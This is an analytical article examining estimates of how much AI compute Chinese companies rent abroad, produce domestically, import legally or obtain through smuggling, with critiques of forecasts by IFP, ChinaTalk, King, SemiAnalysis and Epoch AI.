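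Johor's contracted data center capacity grew almost sixfold, from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts by the summer of 2026, according to the research firm Structure Research, cited by Caijing. Contracted capacity is what customers have agreed to take, including capacity in unfinished buildings and in buildings full of ordinary servers.

Not all of this demand is Chinese, since American cloud companies build in the region too. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of Southeast Asia's data center capacity linked to China at 32 to 63 percent. The wide range suggests it is hard to identify who is behind a building or a lease. The links could include Chinese-owned data centers with American tenants as well as American-owned ones with Chinese tenants, but only the latter might involve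 Chinese companies renting restricted chips.

Caijing also cites Nvidia's sales to Singapore as evidence of the regional boom. Customers billed there accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in late 2023 and, more recently, about 22 percent. Over 99 percent of the equipment went elsewhere, and Caijing says it went to data centers across Southeast Asia. But as Nvidia has stressed, a billing address doesn't show where a chip was delivered, so we can't tell from these figures how many chips reached Johor.

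### How much of IFP's 1 million do the known deals explain?

The table lists deals with a reported customer and number of chips. Each B200 or B300 counts as 2.5 H100e. Tencent has only a "significant portion" of the chips in the Datasection deal, so the lower figure for that deal assumes half of them.

| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | Reported | H100e | Who identified the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
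| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | October 2026 | 100,000–250,000 | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | March 2026 | 90,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Part of 15,000 Blackwells | Late 2025 | 19,000–38,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | December 2026 | 15,000 | Unnamed sources |
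| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | September 2026 | 5,000 | Company filings |
| **Total** | | | | **229,000–398,000** | |

The total leaves out 7,000 chips in Indonesia because ByteDance was only considering them. It also leaves out the 20,000 chips that Moonshot rented from Alibaba, which might be counted twice, once for each company, if Alibaba had itself rented them abroad. Nscale's $3 billion of business with Chinese customers isn't counted separately because it probably includes the two Nscale deals already in the table.

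The known deals therefore account for roughly 23 to 40 percent of the 1 million H100e that IFP expected at the end of 2026. The share may be lower, since some of these chips may not be running by then. The Norwegian deal, the only one in the table that company documents tie to a Chinese customer, is about 0.5 percent of IFP's figure.

Most of IFP's 1 million must come from deals that have attracted less attention, and there is some evidence that many such deals exist. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), says the big Chinese cloud companies rent "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs from Western clouds. Tencent's Oracle lease could be part of that. If the number were 300,000, those GPUs would equal between 300,000 H100e, if they were all H100s, and 750,000 H100e, if they were all B300s. The neocloud deals in the table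 add about 130,000 to 150,000 H100e, so a total near 1 million is possible, but only if most of the chips are recent.

### Is there enough room for 2.8 million?

To reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, Chinese companies would have to rent another 1.8 million, or about 720,000 B300s. Those chips and the cooling and networking equipment around them would all need electricity.

Aolani committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). If all of it was for ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, that is about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Some of the power may be for other customers, but the figure is plausible because a rack of 72 B300s draws roughly 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, before the building's own cooling. At 2.2 kilowatts each, 720,000 chips would need about 1.6 gigawatts.

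That is about 70 percent of the capacity customers had contracted in Johor by the summer of 2026, but only about a tenth of the 15 gigawatts Everlyn and colleagues expect in the Asia-Pacific region outside China at the end of the year. Much of that regional capacity is already in use, so operators would still have to build new sites or replace older servers. Chinese companies can also rent in Europe and elsewhere, as ByteDance did in Norway.

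In September, Aolani signed an agreement with Nvidia that took its planned capacity above 100 megawatts, with sites in Malaysia and the Philippines due in early 2027, according to 界面's *Aolani与英伟达合作，在东南亚扩建AI算力中心基础设施* (2026). A month later it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, starting in the second half of 2027. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, those 500 megawatts could power about 225,000 B300s, or 560,000 H100e, which is nearly a third of the growth IFP expected. But a letter of intent is weaker than a contract, and Aolani says the capacity will also serve global cloud companies and local customers.

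In a SemiAnalysis forecast, Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that large Chinese cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. With steady growth, that would add only about half a gigawatt in 2027, a third of what IFP's forecast would require. The two forecasts measure somewhat different things. Leased data center space can hold ordinary servers or chips that the tenant owns, and the SemiAnalysis figure excludes GPUs rented from Western clouds. It may also miss chips in buildings that a neocloud such as Aolani leases in its own name. Still, if SemiAnalysis is right, most of the growth IFP forecasts would have to come through Western clouds and neoclouds.

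Money may be a tighter limit than electricity. 720,000 chips would cost about $50 billion at the roughly $69,000 per chip implied by the ByteDance plan. Large Chinese companies could probably afford the rent. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, although all three spent more cash than they took in. But the operators have to pay for the hardware before they receive most of the rent. Filling Aolani's additional 500 megawatts with B300s would cost nearly $16 billion, while in March the company was running about $100 million worth of equipment. Customers can help by paying upfront, as Tencent did with Oracle. Lenders may accept a long lease as security, but they would be relying on Chinese tenants still being allowed to use the chips several years later.

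## How reliable is the estimate of rented compute?

The deals that journalists have found account for less than half of the 1 million H100e that IFP expected Chinese companies to rent at the end of 2026. Analysts have to estimate the rest, because nobody outside the cloud companies can count it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King (2026) knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter post from May). Until November 2026, US export rules generally didn't require providers to ask about customers' nationality, so some providers may not know the figure.

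The contracts are private too, and many of the parties don't have to publish accounts. Everlyn and colleagues had the same problem with data centers inside China, where the biggest tenant files no annual report with US regulators and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. They found published estimates of the country's data center capacity that differed by a factor of 15. Rental contracts are much harder to observe than data centers, which can be photographed from a satellite.

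Even a complete list of AI clusters in Southeast Asia wouldn't be enough to determine how much compute Chinese companies rent there, because it wouldn't show who was using the clusters. An operator can divide one cluster among many tenants and change the division from month to month. Tenants can also sublet their compute. Tencent might sublet some of the chips it rents from Oracle to Indonesian or Japanese companies, and it's unclear whether those chips should count as Chinese compute. A Chinese customer can also appear in the records as a Singaporean one, as ByteDance did in Nscale's filings. Even BIS was still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

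### ChinaTalk's count of the supply

ChinaTalk's supply-side model from spring 2026 tries to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, by every route. It has four parts:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
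| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **About 2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

ChinaTalk's demand-side sequel gives a total of 2.7 million for all of China's compute, though the four parts add up to 2.84 million. IFP's forecast of 2.8 million covers only rented compute, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 for remote access. That figure is the largest of the four parts and, in ChinaTalk's words, "the mother of all uncertainties".

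ChinaTalk got that figure from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values. The simulation picked a random value for each input, added them up, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The inputs included clusters abroad that Chinese companies had built for their own use. The biggest variable was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, which isn't in the previous section's table of known deals. A few sites, such as one used by INF Tech, got narrow ranges because their chip counts were confirmed. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, the analyst based the ranges on tender documents and other reports. A final multiplier accounted for undiscovered rentals.

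Running such a simulation more times makes its result vary less but doesn't make it more accurate, since the ranges and the multiplier are still the analyst's judgments. Those judgments can easily change. A similar simulation of smuggling first put the chips smuggled in 2025 at 240,000 H100e. After news of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the analyst raised the lower limit, and the estimate rose by 30 percent to 312,000. One rental contract could change the estimate of rented compute as much. The simulation included some compute for Tencent, but it was run about half a year before China Money Network and others reported the company's lease from Oracle, so it couldn't reflect the lease's size.

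Estimates in this field usually include an allowance for undetected cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e through 2025 and estimated the true number at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases make up about 45 percent of the central estimate. For rentals, known deals account for 23 to 40 percent of IFP's estimate of 1 million, so that estimate doesn't require an unusual amount of undetected activity.

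ChinaTalk's range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its limits, about 1.8 million and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would be near either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, an illustrative calculation gives a 90 percent range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may also cancel out, since a chip that an analyst wrongly counts as smuggled may be missing from the rented column. This doesn't narrow the range for remote access alone, where the high figure is still three times the low one.

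An outside figure gives a rough check on the other three parts. A reader of the article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what an H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000 H100e. The figure probably leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

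ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the remote compute for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems mistaken, because the data that chips constantly exchange during training stays inside the data center. Another reader made a similar objection and suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. A better reason for caution is that some of the million H100e may be in clusters too small for a large training run.

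### The check from the demand side

A second ChinaTalk analyst approached the question from the other end and asked how many chips China would need to do all the AI work it does. The calculation has three steps:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e including training

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e in total

The 237,000 figure is the number of H100e that would have to run around the clock to serve every chatbot, business customer, recommendation feed, video generator and surveillance system. The largest item is business use, at 50,000. To estimate it, ChinaTalk's analyst started with an OpenAI report that about 200 organizations used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would keep about 41,000 H100e busy at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. The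 analyst then added rough guesses for the other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses used 40 percent as much as American ones. Government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together account for 45,000, the number the analyst was least confident in. Casual use adds little, since 300 million people asking a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e.

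The 55 percent is the share of inference chips in use at a given moment. The rest are idle because demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity free for busy periods. For training, the analyst started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and raised that figure by half in the belief that Chinese labs understate their compute. The analyst then scaled this up to twenty labs and state bodies and added video, image and self-driving models, for a total of about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.

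The detailed calculation gives only 558,000 H100e. The forecast reaches 2.8 million by multiplying that figure by five, on the assumption that just 20 percent of China's total stock of chips is in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed, idle between training runs or held in reserve. The total would fall to 1.9 million if the share in use were 30 percent and rise to 5.6 million if it were 10 percent.

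The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes the inference chips that are idle at a given moment and the training chips that are waiting for their next run. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, so the number to divide is the compute that is actually running, which is 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. As an illustration, dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's result. Getting 2.8 million requires 20 percent to be the share of chips that companies have put into service at all. Four out of five chips would then be in storage or in unfinished data centers, which seems too many, even for a country buying chips as fast as it can.

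The two analysts worked separately and compared their numbers only at the end, so neither could adjust their result to match the other's. But the 20 percent figure came from conversations and from the range people commonly propose, and anyone who thinks that a fifth of China's chips are in use must already have some idea of how many chips there are. The agreement between their estimates, 2.7 or 2.8 million and 2.8 million, is therefore weaker support than it looks. The demand-side analyst acknowledged that both estimates might be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

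The check is even weaker for rented compute, because a count of workloads doesn't show whether a company owns or rents the chips that run them. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China from the demand-side total leaves anything from almost nothing to 3.8 million for rented compute, depending on whether the low or high total is used. The central total of 2.8 million leaves 1 million, which matches the estimate well, but the range is too wide for this match to be strong confirmation.

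### King's lower and upper bounds

King wanted to know how much compute China could possibly be renting, and how much the public evidence shows that it is renting. For the upper bound, King started with Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI chips that the leading US companies had sold and removed those that Chinese customers couldn't be renting:

| Step | Remaining (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 |
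| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services | 16 |
| After removing compute set aside for US frontier labs | 11 |
| After sorting out Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 |

For the labs, King included data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need at least three to six months to test new chips and put them into service. The final 9 million is all the compute available to rent commercially worldwide. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if every other customer, including banks, drug companies and universities, used none. King calls the figure outsized compared with what has been reported. ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million would be about 11 percent of it.

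This method can't be made precise enough to measure Chinese rentals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies but don't necessarily use all the capacity of the clouds that supply them. The big clouds also rent out only part of what they own. Google has almost 4 million H100e of its custom chips, and many of them run Google's own products. The method subtracts 5 million H100e for the frontier labs, so a 20 percent error in that figure would be 1 million H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's whole estimate of what China rents.

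King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from investigative journalism, press releases and earnings calls. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. This is surprising, since some deals have presumably never reached the press. The deals in the previous section's table add up to at most 398,000 H100e, and the largest of them became public months after King wrote. King's count must therefore include deals missing from the table, and ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor is probably one of them. The count may also include capacity that wasn't running yet, because King describes compute that China "is renting, or will be renting" in Malaysia. If so, Chinese companies could have been renting less than King's lower bound in May.

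King cites ChinaTalk's estimate of a million rented H100e as similar, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on press reports about the same few companies in Southeast Asia. They also use different figures for the rest of China's compute. King says a million rented H100e would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent, which implies that China has at most about 1.3 million H100e of its own. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million, which would make the increase 56 percent.

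### IFP's two figures for the end of 2026

In December, IFP's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 670,000 B300e outside China at the end of 2026. That is about 1.7 million H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip, or 1.5 million at 2.3, the ratio for the air-cooled B300. The middle of that range, roughly 1.6 million, is 60 percent higher than IFP's October figure of 1 million. King's lower bound is also 670,000, but in H100e, a much smaller unit.

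| Estimate | Refers to | Rented compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) |
| King | May 2026 | Between 670,000 and 9 million |
| IFP, October | End of 2026 | 1 million |
| IFP, December | End of 2026 | About 1.6 million |

The choice of unit can't explain the gap. For 670,000 B300s to equal 1 million H100s, each B300 would have to equal only 1.5 H100s, but it is worth well over 2 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The November rule can't explain the gap either, because it would lower the figure. According to 정, operators with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a license or stop, so most of their leases to those customers could still be running at the end of 2026.

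IFP's October and December figures more likely differ in scope. The compute Chinese companies can access abroad could include chips they own there, for example through a subsidiary in Malaysia, as well as chips they rent. Some subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips during the disputed enforcement gap, and Alibaba runs its own data centers abroad. If the October figure left out owned chips and the December figure included them, both could be right.

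New information probably explains part of the gap too. Tencent's lease from Oracle became public in October, perhaps too late for IFP's first report, and it alone would account for between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap. One estimate may also include unfinished clusters, such as those with a signed contract but no electricity yet, while the other excludes them.

IFP's December estimate of 1.6 million H100e fits ChinaTalk's estimate better than IFP's October estimate of 1 million does. If Chinese companies were already renting about 1 million H100e in the spring, the October estimate would mean that their total had not grown by the end of the year, even though they kept signing new leases. Growth to 1.6 million is much easier to believe. However, ChinaTalk may have counted some clusters before they opened, and its range includes both of IFP's estimates. IFP raised its estimate for the end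 of the year by 60 percent in two months, with that date only weeks away, which suggests that its forecast for the end of 2027 could be wrong by at least as much.

With the higher starting point of 1.6 million H100e, Chinese companies would need to add only 1.2 million in 2027 to reach 2.8 million. That is about 480,000 B300s, compared with 720,000 from the October figure. If they still added the 1.8 million H100e that IFP's October figures imply, they would reach 3.4 million. If their rented compute still grew 2.8-fold, they would reach 4.5 million.

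### What the forecast for 2027 depends on

Weak demand is unlikely to limit the total. In its demand-side article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need at the end of 2026 if its inference work grew twofold, fivefold or tenfold over the year. The estimates were about 5 million, 11 million and 22 million H100e, and even the lowest is more than the 4.6 million that IFP expected China to have. These figures rely on the same doubtful 20 percent, but Moonshot's waiting list for new subscribers also suggests that Chinese developers would use more compute if they could get it.

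The growth in rented compute therefore depends on how much capacity operators abroad announce, what share of it Chinese tenants take, and how much of it opens on time. Since the press accounts give none of IFP's assumptions about these, the following calculation is only an illustration, with inputs chosen to produce the 1.8 million H100e of growth in the forecast:

4.5 million H100e announced for 2027 × 50% rented by Chinese companies × 80% open by December = 1.8 million H100e

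A total of 4.5 million H100e equals 1.8 million B300s, which would need about 4 gigawatts at the 2.2 kilowatts per chip used earlier. Other combinations would give the same result. The next table shows how much compute Chinese companies would be renting at the end of 2027, starting from 1 million H100e, if an input turned out to be 50% lower or 50% higher.

| Input | Halved | Raised by half |
|---|---|---|
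| Announced capacity | 1.9 million | 3.7 million |
| Chinese share of tenants | 1.9 million | 3.7 million |
| Share open on time | 1.9 million | 3.3 million (limited to 100%) |
| Capacity and Chinese share together | 1.5 million | 5.1 million |
| All three | 1.2 million | 6.1 million |

The inputs are multiplied together, so halving any one of them removes 900,000 H100e, about a third of the forecast. The initial 1 million H100e is less vulnerable to this kind of error, because few of the long leases that Tan describes would have ended in 2027 under the old rules.

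A forecast based on announced capacity could be too high if it counts unfinished buildings and letters of intent, such as Aolani's, in full. It could also be too low, because some operators never announce their deals.

The Chinese share of tenants is the hardest input to estimate. The estimate that 32 to 63 percent of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China is only a loose guide. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers, which would limit the Chinese share at each partner to 49 percent. The quota suggests that Chinese customers were taking more than half of the compute at some partners. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that later in November Asian data centers were looking for American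 customers and the rental price of B300s was falling. One would expect both if Chinese tenants had been a large part of the demand, though prices can also fall because operators have installed many new chips.

Delivery dates matter because the forecast is for a single day. If rented compute were due to grow steadily through 2027 but every cluster opened six months late, Chinese companies would have 1.9 million H100e at the end of the year and reach 2.8 million in the middle of 2028. The shortfall would be larger if most of the new clusters were due late in the year. Aolani's additional 500 megawatts would start to open only in the second half of 2027, so a six-month delay would push all of it into 2028.

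These inputs also affect one another. If Chinese companies can't sign the long leases that lenders accept as security, an operator may find other tenants or may not build the cluster. If it doesn't build, the Chinese share and the total capacity fall together, so the row for both inputs is a better guide than either row above it.

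## Where does the rest of China's AI compute come from?

Besides the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies would rent abroad, IFP's forecast includes 6.0 million inside China at the end of 2027. If 65 percent of the combined total is US-designed, the compute inside China consists of about 2.9 million H100e of US-designed chips and 3.1 million of Chinese-designed chips.

ServerNews writes that China's access to compute will nearly double in 2027 and that US-designed chips will make up about 65 percent of "these capacities", which could mean the whole stock or only the part added that year. The whole stock is the more natural reading. If the figure covers only the added part, US-designed chips would be about 60 percent of the total, and China would have roughly 3.6 million H100e of its own design.

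A rough breakdown of China's AI compute at the end of 2026 shows what has to change over the following year. It uses the 22 percent smuggled share from Korean coverage of IFP's report. For legal purchases, it adds a small number of later deliveries to ChinaTalk's estimate of 460,000 H100e. The rest must be Chinese chips. Figures are in millions of H100e.

| Inside China | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Added |
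|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| US-designed chips, smuggled or legal | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

Chinese factories would have to supply 1.0 million H100e in 2027, which looks achievable. The 1.4 million H100e of US-designed chips is harder to explain, because they would have to enter China in a single year and are nearly as much as China had accumulated in all previous years.

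### Chinese-made chips

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Memory companies, mainly CXMT, stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM side by side on a silicon base, where thousands of tiny wires connect them, and Huawei builds the finished chips into servers and clusters.

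US export controls affect this chain in two places. SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Since the end of 2024, Chinese companies have also been unable to buy HBM freely from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which lead the market along with the American company Micron.

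High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently a tighter limit than SMIC's capacity to make logic dies. In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make very large numbers of Ascend dies, a third of the advanced capacity it expected SMIC to have in 2026. But most AI work also needs memory fast enough to keep those dies supplied with data, and CXMT only recently began making HBM in quantity.

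The shortage shows in what Huawei is building. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, using four supplies of memory. The last column converts each row at about 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and 0.8 for the older 910C. (The 910C comes out ahead partly because it has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.)

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100e |
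|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it is at most 6 percent.

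Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls took effect. They bought about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Only 120,000 of the 880,000 H100e use Chinese HBM. CXMT is projected to increase its production for HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. If Huawei could get HBM only from CXMT and made no chips without it, Epoch AI expects that its output would not reach about 1 million H100e a year until 2028.

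According to ServerNews, Huawei said in September 2026 that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Performance doubles with each generation on Huawei's roadmap, so a 960 should be worth about 1 H100e. But the earlier date won't necessarily add much compute in 2027. If a chip is twice as fast but needs twice as much HBM, the same supply of memory yields the same number of H100e.

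Other estimates help test whether 3.1 million H100e of Chinese chips is plausible. ChinaTalk's spring count put the existing stock at about 900,000. Epoch AI credits Huawei with around 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e implies about 1.1 million for the whole industry in 2026. Adding that to the existing stock gives roughly 2.0 million by the end of the year, close to the 2.1 million in the first table, which comes from entirely different figures.

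Suppose that in 2027 Chinese HBM supports 400,000 H100e of Ascends, a number between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028, and that Huawei again makes 380,000 H100e of chips without HBM. With a little smuggled memory, Huawei would produce about 800,000 H100e and the whole industry about 1 million. The stock would reach 3.0 million, so IFP's implied figure is reasonable even without a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing.

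Two other estimates allow for somewhat more. The Council on Foreign Relations found that even 4 million Huawei chips in 2027, which it considered a very aggressive assumption, would provide only 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia's output that year might be around 50 million H100e, assuming a constant growth rate between Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028. Two percent of that is 1 million H100e from Huawei alone. China Money Network reports a projection of 3.5 million Chinese AI chips in 2026, about a million of them made abroad. If they matched the average performance of Huawei's chips, they would equal 2 million H100e, nearly twice the industry figure used above. Many are probably weaker chips for inference, but the higher count makes 3.1 million look cautious.

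### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines evidence about diversion, when chips leave a legitimate supply chain, and resale, when someone in China buys them. Every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so estimates of the two should give about the same total.

To estimate diversion, the analysts listed the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Their central assumption is that a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a range from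 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some selling dozens of chips and others thousands. The analysts assumed that each seller sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per year, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

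Epoch AI then calculated the combined estimate and its 90 percent range by averaging random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. Both depend heavily on the same kind of reporting, and some of the same chips appear in both, so the range should probably be wider.

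Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented compute: the alleged Supermicro diversion (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed, the Singaporean operator described earlier (111,000 H100e). According to Grunewald (2026), *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the Supermicro servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to see how they could all have been running there.

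The evidence that Megaspeed's chips were smuggled has weakened since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of the company's chips in an audit in late 2025, but it later said that "substantially" all of them had been identified during visits to more warehouses. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none were smuggled, which would make the documented total about 171,000 H100e. But Grunewald cites reporting by The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China in shipments that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, allegedly helped arrange. That would be half of all the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. It isn't clear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases, and Singapore's inquiry into Huang ended for lack of evidence.

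Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists' sources. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The Supermicro case and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia imply a price of $18,000 to $28,000 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to 120,000 to 180,000 H100e. This is consistent with Epoch AI's larger total, since Malaysia is only one smuggling route.

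A gap like this doesn't prove smuggling because, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's, even if the trade is legal. Ordinary servers, which need no license, also share a customs code with AI servers. The price is stronger evidence of smuggling, since the servers in question from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about what a server with eight advanced AI chips costs and far more than an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be 400,000 to 620,000 H100e if it were all AI chips.

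They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, based on SemiAnalysis's own supply-chain data, but they don't say over what period. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, typical for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100e. If the chips were B200s or B300s, at 2.2 kilowatts each, the total would be 1.7 million H100e. The total would be much lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included H20s, which China bought legally until they became restricted in April 2025, because an H20 does about a sixth of the arithmetic of an H100 but uses more than half as much power.

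| Evidence | Period | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cases alleged in public | 2024–2025 | 282,000 |
| Gap in Malaysia's trade with China | 2024–2025 | 120,000–180,000 |
| ChinaTalk's estimate | Through 2025 | 452,000 (193,500–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI's estimate | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| $11 billion of suspect trade | 2026 | 400,000–620,000 |
| 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips | Not stated | 1.1–1.7 million |
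| IFP's 22 percent share | End of 2026 | 1.0 million |

IFP's share is consistent with most of these. To get from Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e to 1.0 million, smugglers would have to bring in about 350,000 in 2026. They brought in an estimated 480,000 in 2025, and the trade figures for 2026 suggest a similar amount or more. IFP's figure could easily be too low, but Epoch AI's range alone runs from 6 to 35 percent of China's 4.6 million H100e.

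The individual cases that authorities and researchers can document are tiny by comparison. Malaysia has required permits for shipping US AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than 1,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million over three years and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the trade.

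### Legal imports

Until 2025 the main legal import was the H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100e, before the US required a license for it in April 2025. The US lifted the restriction in July, but IFP reported that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another reduced-performance chip that Nvidia made for China, "ostensibly to promote adoption of domestic alternatives".

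In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for it and comparable chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, exporters must submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. The rule also caps sales to China at 50 percent of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, puts the cap at about 890,000 chips.

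Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, under 5 percent of the cap and less than 1 percent of China's total compute. IAPS had expected hundreds of thousands of sales.

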